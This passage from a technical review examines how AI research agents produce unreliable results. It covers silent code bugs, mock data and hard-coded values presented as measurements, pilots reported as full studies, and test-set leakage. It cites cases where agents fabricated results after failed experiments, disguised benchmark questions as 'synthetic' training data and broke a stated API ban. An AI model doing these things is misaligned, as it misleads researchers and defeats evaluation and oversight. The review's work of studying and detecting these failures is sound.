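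Beel and colleagues saw both code that failed to run and code that ran with a silent bug in their early test of The AI Scientist, which used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Five of the 12 ideas never ran, and the agent often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. The cross-validation experiment ran without errors, but the number of folds stayed at 2 when it should have varied from 2 to 5. The agent added 818 characters to the code in the first round, and the file's length did not change in the next four. This is consistent with the agent stopping its edits once a program runs, although it did revise some of the other working experiments. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since later models write working code far more reliably.

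*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) explains the same bug as drift between the plan and the code. The AI Scientist had no lasting record that tied each requirement in the plan to a check on the code and results, so nothing compared the values it tested with the values it had meant to test. One line could have made the comparison:

```python
assert set(parts_tested) == {2, 3, 4, 5}
```

The program would then have stopped with an error message that the agent could respond to. Checks like this catch only mistakes that someone anticipates, and an agent that misunderstands the experiment may write the same misunderstanding into the check.

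Some agents fail to investigate even when the output is plainly wrong. In one computational electrodynamics task from *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, the coding agent Codex wrote scripts that ran to completion but produced no output. Agents almost never traced such problems to their cause. They typically accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases they made up results. An empty file is much easier to notice than an accuracy that is half a point too high, so agents probably catch silent bugs with plausible output even less often.

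Agents also do not seem to become more careful after an error they have not noticed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extend a program in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. After a stage failed its hidden tests, the agents never noticed the error in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a successful one. The projects were general software, but research agents also build later experiments on code from earlier ones.

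### How often silent bugs occur

Counting error messages doesn't measure how common silent bugs are. *Paper2Code* (2025) ran 90 programs that a language model had generated from machine-learning papers, without debugging them first. Only four succeeded, and 51 failed because of packages that were missing or could not be imported. Its developers suggest that packaging problems are more common than logic errors, but they classified the programs by error message, and many logic errors produce none. The four programs that succeeded could contain silent bugs, and so could the other 86.

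Audits that read the code come closer, but most count every mismatch between the paper and the code, including undisclosed shortcuts and careless descriptions of correct programs as well as silent bugs. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories produced by research agents and found at least one mismatch in 28 (29%). The most common type, with ten cases, was a substantive difference between the method in the paper and the method in the code. In four cases the code left out something the paper claimed, and in one it contained only a dummy version. *Beyond the Text* suggests that agents change their code to improve performance without documenting the change, although a mismatch alone does not establish the motive.

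In eight of the repositories, the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the code did not match the claims. Rerunning a program misses many silent bugs because the faulty code returns the same wrong number each time. Agreement with a known answer can also mislead. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that matched a published value almost exactly, but on a different subset of the data than the original claim was about.

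Meng and colleagues found a much wider range when they compared the methods described in papers with the code. The two matched in 3 of 15 papers by AutoResearchClaw, 12 of 15 by a system called AI-Researcher, and 14 of 15 by ScientistOne, the team's own system. Many of these mismatches are probably not coding errors. The stage of AutoResearchClaw that writes the paper gets no information about how the program works, so it can misdescribe a correct program. The AI-Researcher papers typically described a more sophisticated procedure than the code carried out, which could result from a bug, a shortcut or an exaggeration.

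The rate of silent failures is clearer for security repairs, where the intended result is easier to define. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 attempts by seven agent frameworks, or about 17%. Test suites and reviews by language models were not enough to detect them. The same rate can't be assumed to hold for experiment code, but the repair agents had the advantage of tests written by other people, while a research agent usually has to write its own.

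Silent bugs are also hard to count because whether code is wrong depends on its specification. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had models from two families look for errors in 81 scientific programs that had failed a benchmark's tests. The models read each program sixteen times in all. Under one wording of the task, every reading missed the errors in 7 of the 81 programs. Under another wording, every reading missed them in 19 of the same 81. Two human raters judged that for most of these programs (4 of the 7 and 13 of the 19), the task description did not settle what the correct code would be. An earlier expert review had also found contradictory instructions and faulty reference answers in the benchmark, so some of the 81 "defective" programs may be correct.

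### Bugs as a cause of wrong conclusions

Silent bugs may be common and still cause only a small share of wrong conclusions. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to find where wrong conclusions begin. They gave agents the research question, data and measure of success from each of 30 published studies of how language models behave, but withheld the design and findings. They broke each agent's conclusion into claims and compared these with the published ones. The best of four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average F1 score of 46.7 out of 100. Most runs date from August 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

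A language model compared the full record of each run with the original paper and proposed the stage at which each error first arose: planning, implementation (writing the code), execution (running it) or forming the conclusion. Wang and colleagues reviewed these labels. In all four agents, most errors arose in planning or in forming the conclusion.

In one task, the agents made a planning error. The original study tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. It isolated the effect of race by removing every indication of race from the patient descriptions and then putting selected ones back. The agents consistently failed to set up this comparison, so their programs could have answered the wrong question even without any bugs.

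But the analysis probably understates the role of silent bugs. It assigns each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, so it doesn't count a bug that follows a poor plan. It also counts only bugs noticed by the model that read the records, and one of its examples of an implementation error, a program that fails to extract answers and scores zero on every dataset, is easy to notice. The stages can overlap too. In one run on the medical question, the agent's program could interpret only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 replies, and the agent concluded from those that race made no difference. The lost replies suggest a problem in the code, but drawing a firm conclusion from the rest was also an error of interpretation.

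All 30 studies needed little computing, and many mainly involved sending questions to a language model and scoring the replies, which leaves less room for errors in training code. Wang and colleagues added ten studies from computer vision and neural-network analysis and ran three of the agents on them. On the tasks that needed more computing, the main source of failure shifted from planning to implementation and execution. Time limits caused part of this shift, since one agent exceeded its 60-minute budget on three of the five neural-network tasks.

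## Experiments replaced by simulated data, fixed values or smaller tests

In a substitution, unlike a silent bug, the agent knowingly replaces part of the experiment with something easier. For example, an agent that can't download an image dataset might generate random images and train the classifier on those. The training is real and the accuracy is correct for the random images, but the report is false if it presents that accuracy as a result on the original dataset.

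### Three kinds of substitution

The agent invents data or generates it from a formula, then reports, for example, the accuracy on mock images as the accuracy on the named dataset. Programmers routinely use mock data to check that their code runs, and many statistical studies use simulated data because whoever generated it knows the right answer. Both uses are legitimate if the report is open about them.

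An agent may leave out part of the experiment and use *a simulated or fixed value* in place of its output. In the learning-rate experiment, the function that should measure accuracy might return 0.90 plus random noise. This is a sensible way to test the plotting code while the real function is unfinished. A fixed value can also stay in the final study as a stated assumption, such as an epidemic model's infection rate taken from earlier work. But if the value replaces the quantity the experiment was meant to measure, the report can't present it as a result.

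An agent may run a smaller or easier experiment than the one planned, with fewer images, a shorter training run, a smaller model or a simpler algorithm. Researchers with limited budgets routinely do the same, and the report is false only if it describes the planned experiment instead of the one that was run.

A substitution is legitimate when the report discloses it and the task allows it. A report that discloses a substitution is truthful but can still fail to answer the question. If a person asked how the schedule performs on a particular dataset, a paper that openly reports results on mock images leaves that question open. The disclosure at least lets the person see what is missing.

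Presenting mock data as real data, or a typed-in value as a measurement, is both substitution and fabrication. If an agent runs a smaller experiment and presents it as a larger one, that is only substitution, because the numbers came from a real experiment.

### A pilot reported as the full study

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. An agent runs a pilot with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images to check its code, then runs out of time. Its paper reports the pilot's accuracy as the result of training and testing on the whole dataset.

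The images are real, the classifier was trained on them, and the program measured its accuracy correctly. Running the pilot was also legitimate. It became a substitution only when it took the place of the full study in the paper, so an auditor can't identify this case from the code alone.

The case is also a misattribution, but "substitution" describes it better if the full study never ran, because the logs then contain no correct number to replace the one in the paper.

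The false sample size also makes the accuracy look about three times as precise as it is. With an accuracy near 90%, the standard error from testing on *n* images is √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*), which is 0.95 percentage points for the 1,000 images tested and 0.30 for the 10,000 reported.

A paper that names the dataset but gives no sample size is harder to classify. Most readers will assume that the agent used the whole dataset, so the omission misleads them almost as much as a false number would. Luo and colleagues found that one Agent Laboratory run used a subset without disclosing it.

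The pilot would count as data fabrication under FabScore, which audits papers claim by claim. Chen and colleagues tell their coding agent to apply that label when, for example, a paper describes 1,000 samples and the repository contains 10. The label therefore covers both invented data and real datasets that are smaller than the paper states.

### Reasons behind FabScore's verdicts

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the flagged claims, list common reasons for the verdicts, and then assign each claim to a reason. The table covers the data and experiment verdicts.

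| Verdict | Reason | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication (99 claims) | Mock data in place of the real data described | 64.6% |
| | Dataset name wrong or non-existent | 21.2% |
| | Data values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14.1% |
| Experiment fabrication (1,174 claims) | Simulation or fixed value in place of a component | 44.6% |
| | Formula or metric coded incorrectly | 24.0% |
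| | Order or logic of steps differs from the paper | 18.8% |
| | Model or dataset unavailable | 3.8% |
| | Other coding bug | 3.5% |

The percentages are shares of totals that differ greatly in size. Mock data accounts for about 64 claims, and simulated or fixed values for about 524. Together they make up about 40% of the claims FabScore labelled as fabricated. The wrong formulas (24.0%) belong mostly with silent bugs, except where the agent knowingly chose an easier formula. No row covers smaller experiments, so the table doesn't show how common they are.

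Most verdicts of each type also came from a single source. MLR-Agent's papers supplied 72 of the 99 data verdicts, and submissions to the Agents4Science conference supplied 883 of the 1,174 experiment verdicts. The percentages are shares of claims, not of papers. The split between data and experiment verdicts is approximate. Researchers who checked a sample agreed with the type FabScore assigned to 119 of the 142 fabrications they confirmed. Chen and colleagues report no similar check of the reasons.

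One conference submission shows how a simulated value can pass for a measurement. The paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. It defined the success rate as the fraction of episodes, or attempts at a task, that reach the goal within a limited number of steps. Code that followed this definition would look roughly like this:

```python
successes = 0
for episode in episodes:
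    successes += reaches_goal(method, episode, step_limit)
success_rate = successes / len(episodes)
```

The evaluation script instead did something closer to this:

```python
base_success_rate = 0.85
success_rate = np.random.normal(base_success_rate, spread)
```

The second version draws a random number from a bell curve centred on 0.85, so it would return much the same result however well BiCA worked. The "± 4.5" is the spread of these random numbers, but it looks like ordinary variation between experiments. If a method really succeeded 85% of the time, estimates from about 63 episodes each would vary by that amount.

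To find the problem, an auditor has to read the evaluation code and notice that it never runs an episode. Rerunning the script or averaging over more runs would not expose it, as is true of many silent bugs.

Another submission claimed that its method for detecting anomalies in changing networks improved F1 by 15–30% over existing models on real datasets. The repository contained a typed-in list of F1 scores labelled "Our Method" and a comment saying that the code created synthetic data "for demonstration", but no such comparison on any real dataset. Although the scores were also hard-coded, FabScore classified this as data fabrication, which takes priority over its other labels. The comment suggests that the agent was not trying to hide the synthetic data, at least when it wrote the code, but the paper did not disclose it.

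### Substitution after a failed experiment

The most widely quoted rate for this behaviour comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author as FabScore. *MLR-Bench* collected 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. It tested idea generation on all 201 tasks but the experiment stage on only ten, chosen by hand as suitable for testing coding agents. For each of the ten, Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the task, an idea and a detailed proposal, and had the use of a computer with four graphics processors.

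In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiment. The claim that agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases is based on this count. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. The count also depends on a judge built on two language models, which had access to the code and logs.

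A separate check on the same ten tasks gives the finding some support. The team used the two judge models to flag invented results and methods that a paper described but its code did not contain, and human annotators then verified the flagged cases. The check covered MLR-Agent and The AI Scientist-v2. Both used OpenAI's o4-mini for most of the work, and Claude Code ran MLR-Agent's experiments. Each problem appeared in more than half of the tasks for both systems, and in almost all of The AI Scientist-v2's papers. The annotators saw only the flagged cases, so they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find problems the models had missed.

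In the logs, substitutions often followed errors or missing software packages, even when the agent had explicit instructions not to fabricate results. In one case, a human reviewer found a paper's R² scores unrealistic (R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model explains), and the judge found from the code that the results were invalid. When Chen and colleagues read the log, they saw that the agent had generated simulated results after failing to run the experiment.

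The 80% rate describes agents from the first half of 2025 and is not a reliable estimate for current ones. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found hard-coded results presented as computed in 2 of 135 submissions by 2026 agents, although that category is narrower than MLR-Bench's. *PRBench* still found the behaviour in early 2026, when it tested agents on 30 paper-reproduction tasks.

In several PRBench tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code and then ran into an error, poor convergence or slow execution. It then filled the required output files with hard-coded values, hand-fitted curves or results from a simplified formula instead of fixing the problem. PRBench does not report how often this happened. Its best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering the required outputs but 21% for the accuracy of the data in them. Both substitutions and ordinary errors contribute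 to that gap.

One task involved the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for calculating the states of many interacting quantum particles. It builds up the system in a warm-up phase, then sweeps back and forth across it to refine the answer. The agent's code had a function for each stage, but the sweeping function only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential decay curves from hard-coded constants instead of using the simulation's output. The values in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

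Agents also replaced difficult algorithms with easier ones. For the same quantum method, some used exact diagonalisation, a brute-force calculation that works for very small systems but soon requires too much computation as they grow. In a nuclear-physics task, the agent was supposed to solve equations in which the particles and the forces acting on them depend on each other, but it held the forces fixed and solved a much simpler equation. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, and the task allowed an error of only 0.5 MeV. A check on binding energies alone would probably have missed the substitution.

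### Tools and datasets named but never used

In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) found similar substitutions while testing SAGE, a research system designed to recover from failed experiments. They compared SAGE with The AI Scientist-v2 and with a simpler version of SAGE on 12 topics, using the same underlying model and budget.

One of The AI Scientist-v2's papers claimed to have used MadGraph and Pythia, two standard programs for simulating particle collisions, but its code ran neither. The code instead fitted a simple formula, a stand-in for the main component, to mock labels it had generated itself. A good fit to such labels shows that the code can recover the agent's own assumptions, but it provides no evidence about particle physics.

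Another paper described using the quantum-computing library Qiskit with a model of hardware noise, but its code used a different library, PennyLane, without a noise model. The change of library may make little difference to the results. Leaving out the noise is more serious, because hardware errors are a central obstacle in quantum computing, and a method that works without them may fail when they occur.

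One of SAGE's papers also listed Friedman-1, an artificial dataset generated by a formula, when the experiment had used California Housing, which contains real house prices. Since real data replaced artificial data, the mismatch looks more like a careless description than a shortcut.

To catch invented numbers, SAGE compares every number in a results table with the recorded measurements and blanks out any that differ by more than 1%. An accuracy measured on the wrong dataset passes this check because the program did measure it. Ma and colleagues say that checking the named methods, datasets and libraries against the code is an open problem. They give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

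### Ideas that are too hard, or rewards for finishing

In FabScore, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take shortcuts because the research ideas are too complex for them to implement. In MLR-Bench and PRBench, substitutions tended to follow failed attempts, which fits this explanation. The lack of data fabrication in papers by the original AI Scientist also fits, but its templates both made the work easier and supplied fixed datasets, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

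Difficulty explains why an experiment fails, but not why the agent hides the failure in its paper. An agent that can't build a component could say so. The PRBench tasks were also feasible, since physicists had reproduced every paper themselves and checked that the computations could run within a few hours. Agents sometimes hard-coded outputs even though the instructions banned it.

The alternative explanation is that agents learn to produce work that looks finished because finished work earns higher scores. Chen and colleagues propose a version of this in MLR-Bench, but also suggest that some ideas were infeasible and that the agents could not check this in advance. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and none of these studies examined how the models were trained.

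The way researchers grade agents makes the second explanation plausible. On one statistics topic, SAGE used up its repair attempts without obtaining a measurement and declined to write a paper, while a simpler version of the system wrote one with unsupported claims. Ma and colleagues used a grading scheme designed to credit honest abstention, but the unsupported paper received 4 out of 10, SAGE received no score, and they counted the topic in favour of the simpler version. In their main comparison, a missing paper scored zero. Training a model on scores like these would reward it more for writing a bad paper than for writing none.

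Instructions can create the same pressure without any training. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in research agents, includes a prompt that makes completing the task and producing a high-quality report the agent's primary goal. The prompt also tells the agent that nobody will answer questions and that it must not pause or ask for help. If the agent replies in text without using a tool before it has finished, the session ends and the task counts as failed. An agent that stops to explain why an experiment can't run could therefore fail for doing so.

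But pressure to finish can't be the full explanation either. On four other topics in the study by Ma and colleagues, the simpler version got no usable results and declined to write a paper. The same system, with the same instructions, reported some failures but not others.

*PRBench* suggests a third possible explanation, that an instruction given at the start loses its influence during a long task. Information can also get lost between stages, as with the comment about synthetic data that never reached the paper. In these cases, the substitution can happen even if the agent gains nothing from it.

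An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying task difficulty and the reward for admitting failure. Some agents would receive working code for the hardest component, and others would have to write it. Within each group, half would have to submit a complete paper, while the other half could earn full credit for an accurate account of what went wrong. The researchers would count failed experiments and undisclosed substitutions separately.

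If difficulty is the main cause, giving agents working code should greatly reduce undisclosed substitutions, while giving them credit for admitting failure should have little effect. If pressure to finish is the main cause, the credit should reduce undisclosed substitutions even when just as many experiments fail. Another group of agents could receive a reminder of the rules and a list of every placeholder in the code just before writing the paper. If this group made fewer undisclosed substitutions, that would suggest the agents had forgotten instructions or lost information.

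Even if the credit had no effect, training could still be the cause, because a habit learned in training might survive a change of instructions. Testing this would require two versions of the same model, only one of which had been rewarded for disclosing failures. In FabScore, Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a training signal, which would come close to this test if the developers kept an otherwise identical model for comparison.

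## Data leakage and test-set contamination

An agent can use the right data and still report a misleading score if the evaluation data leaks into training or the choice of model. The size of a leak is the gap it creates:

gap = average measured score − expected score on new data

"New data" means fresh examples from the population the paper makes claims about. The average is over repetitions of the whole experiment, each with newly drawn data, because a single experiment without leakage also shows a gap by chance. A larger test set shrinks the chance gap but not the gap from leakage.

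Test-set contamination can make a comparison between two methods unfair even when both use the same data. Suppose 30% of the test images also appear in the training set. A classifier that correctly classifies all the images it was trained on and 90% of new ones has a measured accuracy of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 90 = 93%, three points too high. A second classifier is just as accurate on new images but memorises less, and correctly classifies 95% of the images it was trained on. Its measured accuracy is 91.5%. A paper comparing the two would report a 1.5-point improvement, although they are equally accurate on new images.

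Overfitting also involves memorised training data, but a clean test set shows the problem because an overfitted model does badly on new examples. Leakage makes this check unreliable because it contaminates the test set itself.

### Eight types from human research

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton University) divides leakage into eight types in three groups. These types cover every case in the paper's survey of human-written papers. The examples in the table are illustrative.

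| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No split | The agent measures accuracy on the images it trained on |
| | Preprocessing before the split | The agent fills in missing values with averages over all records, including the test records |
| | Feature selection before the split | The agent picks the genes that best separate the patients, then divides the patients into sets |
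| | Duplicates | Copies of one image land in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | A feature encodes the label | A model predicts pneumonia from records that list the antibiotic prescribed for it |
| Test data from the wrong distribution | Wrong time | A model trained on data from 2025 "predicts" events of 2023 |
| | Related examples | Scans of one patient land in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out borderline cases |

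Splitting the data at random before preprocessing and feature selection prevents leaks from those steps, but it can cause others. If each patient has several scans, a random split will put some patients in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The agent has to split by patient, which requires noticing that the rows are related. No split fixes the antibiotic leak, because that column reveals the diagnosis in every row. A doctor using the model would not have that information before making the diagnosis.

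Sampling bias fits the usual definition of leakage poorly. If the test set leaves out the hard cases, the score overstates performance on new data even though no information about the test set has reached the model. This counts as leakage if the definition is based on the gap between the test score and performance on new data, but not if it is based on the flow of information. Audits of agents also differ on whether to count it.

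### How feature selection makes noise look predictive

Selecting features before splitting the data can make test results surprisingly misleading. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generate 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and give each sample 5,000 random features that are unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has an expected error of 50% on new samples.

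Each of 50 simulations picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples before running cross-validation. The classifier gives each held-out sample the class of its nearest neighbour in the training data. The average cross-validated error is 3%.

This happens because there are so many features. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. About 100 of the 5,000 features (2%) will therefore have a correlation stronger than about 0.33 in either direction, and these are the ones selected. In each of them, the two classes differ by at least 0.7 standard deviations in these 50 samples, and together the 100 features separate the classes almost perfectly.

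New samples would not show these differences. The held-out samples do, because they helped to choose the features. The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only the training part:

```python
# Leaks: all samples help to choose the features
best = top_features(X, y, 100)
error = cross_validate(classifier, X[:, best], y)

# Does not leak: each fold chooses its own features
errors = []
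for train, held_out in folds:
    best = top_features(X[train], y[train], 100)
    classifier.fit(X[train][:, best], y[train])
    errors.append(error_rate(classifier, X[held_out][:, best], y[held_out]))
```

The second version gives an error of about 50%. The faulty version is shorter and gives a far lower error, so an agent looking for a good score has little reason to question it.

### Repeated choice on the test score

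An agent can leak test-set information by picking the model with the best test score, even if no training run used the test data. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a classifier with different learning-rate schedules, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test images. The standard error of each score is 0.95 points. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 91.8%. Versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same images, which makes the gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best would average about 91.3%.

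*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls repeated use of test data to choose between candidates multi-test leakage. Luo and colleagues argue that the risk is greater with agents than with people, because agents can quickly generate many candidates and keep the best. In both systems they tested, the step that picks experiments could see test scores.

### Test items in the language model's own training data

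Test questions can also reach a language model long before the experiment begins. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) separates this contamination from leakage that occurs when a pipeline runs, because the two need different remedies. An agent can write a flawless pipeline and still get an inflated score if it tests a prompting method on a model that has already seen the questions. The agent is itself a language model, so its success may also partly reflect memory of a public dataset's answers or of which methods worked on it.

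*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways that test material gets into training data. Developers collect training text from the web, which can include a benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions also reproduce the benchmark's problems. The question-and-answer sets used for later training can contain similar items. Some developers deliberately include test items to raise their scores.

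*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's models, describes a search for questions from 30 benchmarks in the data for post-training, the stage that follows general training on text. The search combined two measures of text similarity with a language model that checked each candidate match. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Simple text matching would have missed some of them, since the matches can include paraphrases and translations. The figures cover only data that the developers caught before post-training, and exclude the much larger body of text used in general training.

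Researchers can estimate the effect of contamination on scores by writing a new version of a benchmark and comparing results on the two versions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research agents, cites GSM1k, a re-creation of a well-known set of school mathematics problems, on which accuracy fell by up to 8% among the models tested. Small differences in difficulty between the two sets could account for some of that drop. The survey also describes search-time contamination, in which an agent finds the answer on the live web during the evaluation. This can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when its developers built it, and many research agents have web access.

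Contamination is hard to detect from the finished model. Most methods look for signs that the model has memorised the questions and answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) simulated contamination by giving advanced reasoning models a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Existing memorisation-based methods detected almost no evidence of it, even when the contamination was extensive. A negative result from such a method is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

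### A task with a known ceiling

Luo and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids contamination and exposes one form of leakage. They invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, so that it could not be in the systems' training data. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row based on a combination of conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". The agent must build a classifier that predicts the decision, using 20,000 rows for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

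The team then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in the validation and test sets only or in all three, without telling the agent. If a fraction *e* of the test labels is wrong and a classifier applies the true rule correctly to a fraction *a* of the rows, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 20% noise this equals 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which cannot exceed 0.8. Even a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly is marked wrong on the flipped labels. To do better on average, it would need information about which labels the team flipped, and only the test labels contain that information. A score well above the ceiling therefore means that test labels have leaked, provided the agent used the supplied test set.

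The design can't rule out leakage in a system whose score stays below the ceiling. A classifier that would score 60% without leakage could gain 15 points from leaked labels and still pass. This limitation matters here because seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

Each system ran 20 times, five times per combination of noise level and setting. Six of the 40 runs exceeded their ceiling:

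| System | Run | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 16 | 70% | 71.00% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 80% | 80.30% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 7 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 11 | 70% | 97.48% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 13 | 70% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues found that the systems had sampled part of the supplied data or generated their own, and the papers did not always disclose this. They found no training on test data behind any of these scores. Agent Laboratory's run 16 used a subset. A score one point over the ceiling is unremarkable on a small sample, since the standard error on 1,000 rows would be about 1.4 points.

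Sampling alone can't plausibly explain the scores of 100%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen rows contain no wrong label is about 2 in 10 billion. Those runs more likely used newly generated data without the added noise, so the ceiling does not apply to them. Agent Laboratory also generated its own data in run 11, but it scored 66% against a ceiling of 70%, so the score alone would not have revealed this.

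Seven of the 40 runs therefore involved substituted or reduced data, and none involved the leakage that the experiment was designed to detect. Even if the ceiling caught every leak, zero cases in 40 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Whether the seven runs count as leakage also depends on the definition. Luo and colleagues do not count them because no test information reached training. But an accuracy of 100% is far above the task's maximum expected accuracy of 80%, and it would fit the group for test data from the wrong distribution in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy.

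### Held-out data in open research problems

Newer agents show more direct misuse of held-out data. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues flagged 23 of 135 submissions (17%) for using held-out data in development. Each of the nine agents had between one and four such cases. But *Beyond fabrication*, which uses the same verdicts, reports that criteria for test-set leakage "almost never fire".

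The figures differ partly because *Beyond fabrication* counts criteria rather than submissions. If each of the 23 submissions had failed one criterion because of a problem with held-out data, those failures would be about 1% of the 2,376 integrity verdicts.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because *Beyond fabrication* also calculates failure rates within families of similar criteria. If every submission had one criterion on test-set leakage and 23 failed it, the rate in that family would be 17%, which is higher than the 8% for dishonest baselines and hard to describe as "almost never".

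The rest of the difference probably comes from how each study defines the category. Lee and colleagues grouped the violations that the judge recorded in failing submissions. If an agent promised to tune its method on validation data but used held-out data, its submission could have failed the criterion on following its stated plan, and the violation would still belong in their category. *Beyond fabrication* sorts by the name of the criterion, so it would count this case as a departure from the plan. It also treats test-set leakage as a form of overt cheating, alongside hard-coded values, whereas "used in development" can include a careless choice of settings. A list of the criteria that the 23 submissions failed would show whether this explanation is right.

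The count by submission is more useful to a reader deciding how far to trust a score, because a single use of held-out data can compromise a paper's main result no matter how many other criteria the paper passes.

### Agents that train on the benchmark

In post-training tasks, an agent must improve a language model through further training, and a benchmark measures the improvement. The easiest way to raise the score is to train on the benchmark's questions. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on such tasks and uses a judge to inspect each run's code, training scripts and data for contamination and the use of forbidden models.

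When the developers extended the evaluation to more agents, the audit produced 23 contamination flags across five of them. Among the newly tested agents, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations in any run. The 23 flags are a count, not a rate, so they can't be compared with the 23 submissions flagged in *Into the Unknown*. Contamination rates varied substantially between agents.

Most commonly, agents downloaded the benchmark's evaluation data from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and trained on it. Several did this with BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. Other agents wrote evaluation questions into their data-preparation scripts and labelled them "synthetic" examples, or figured out how the evaluation worked and built training data around it.

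An agent that downloads a dataset with a familiar name could just be careless, since many benchmarks come with a legitimate training portion. It is harder to explain as carelessness when an agent puts test questions in a script and labels them "synthetic". This is both leakage and specification gaming, because it raises the measured score without making the model correspondingly better at new tasks. An auditor who checks only the scoring code will miss it, because the agent doesn't change that code.

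*PostTrainBench* found that agents often showed awareness of contamination, but that this awareness did not reliably prevent violations. A violation of another rule suggests one reason. About two and a half hours into a run, an agent acknowledged that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data, but it later did so when it no longer had access to the restriction. Agents could lose access to a ban on using test data in the same way during a long task, although this would not explain why an agent disguised test questions as synthetic data.

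*PostTrainBench* and the experiment by Luo and colleagues do not necessarily conflict. The pattern task used by Luo and colleagues came with its own training data, and its test set had no public copy to download. In post-training tasks, agents have to find or create the training data themselves, and the benchmark's own test data is the closest match they can find.

### What automated checks can catch

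Some leaks come from ordinary coding habits. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* claims that a language model asked to build a classifier will evaluate it on the test set because most of the examples the model learned from do so, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents an agent for machine-learning engineering, also reports that generated scripts could use test data while preparing the training data. Before running any solution, the system extracts the data-preparation code, asks a language model to check it for leakage, and replaces it with a corrected version if necessary.

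Other tools look for known patterns in the code. Truong and colleagues built a code editor extension that finds overlap between the training and test sets, preprocessing before the split, and repeated testing. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* cites an earlier tool that detected the same three types with 92.9% accuracy, but argues for software that refuses to carry out operations that leak data. Neither approach is likely to detect that a column such as "antibiotic prescribed" gives away the diagnosis, because that depends on what the column means.

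*bioLeak* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, searches for near-duplicate samples and for features too closely associated with the label. It also compares the model's score with the scores for shuffled labels. In one example, the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.54, which is 0.04 above the shuffled result. Such a difference suggests some predictive signal, but the developers caution that it can't show whether leakage inflated that signal.

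In the noise example, shuffling the labels exposes the leak if the agent then repeats the whole procedure, including feature selection. The faulty version still has an error of about 3%, even though shuffled labels can't be predictable. If the agent instead keeps the 100 features it has already chosen and shuffles the labels afterwards, the error rises to about 50%, which makes the original 3% look like evidence of a real effect.

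All these checks can miss repeated selection by test score. A code checker may detect a script that tests several models on the same data, but an agent can run a clean script 20 times with different settings and keep the best result. Each version of the script would pass inspection, and the other 19 runs would appear only in the logs.

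## Single runs and noise read as improvement

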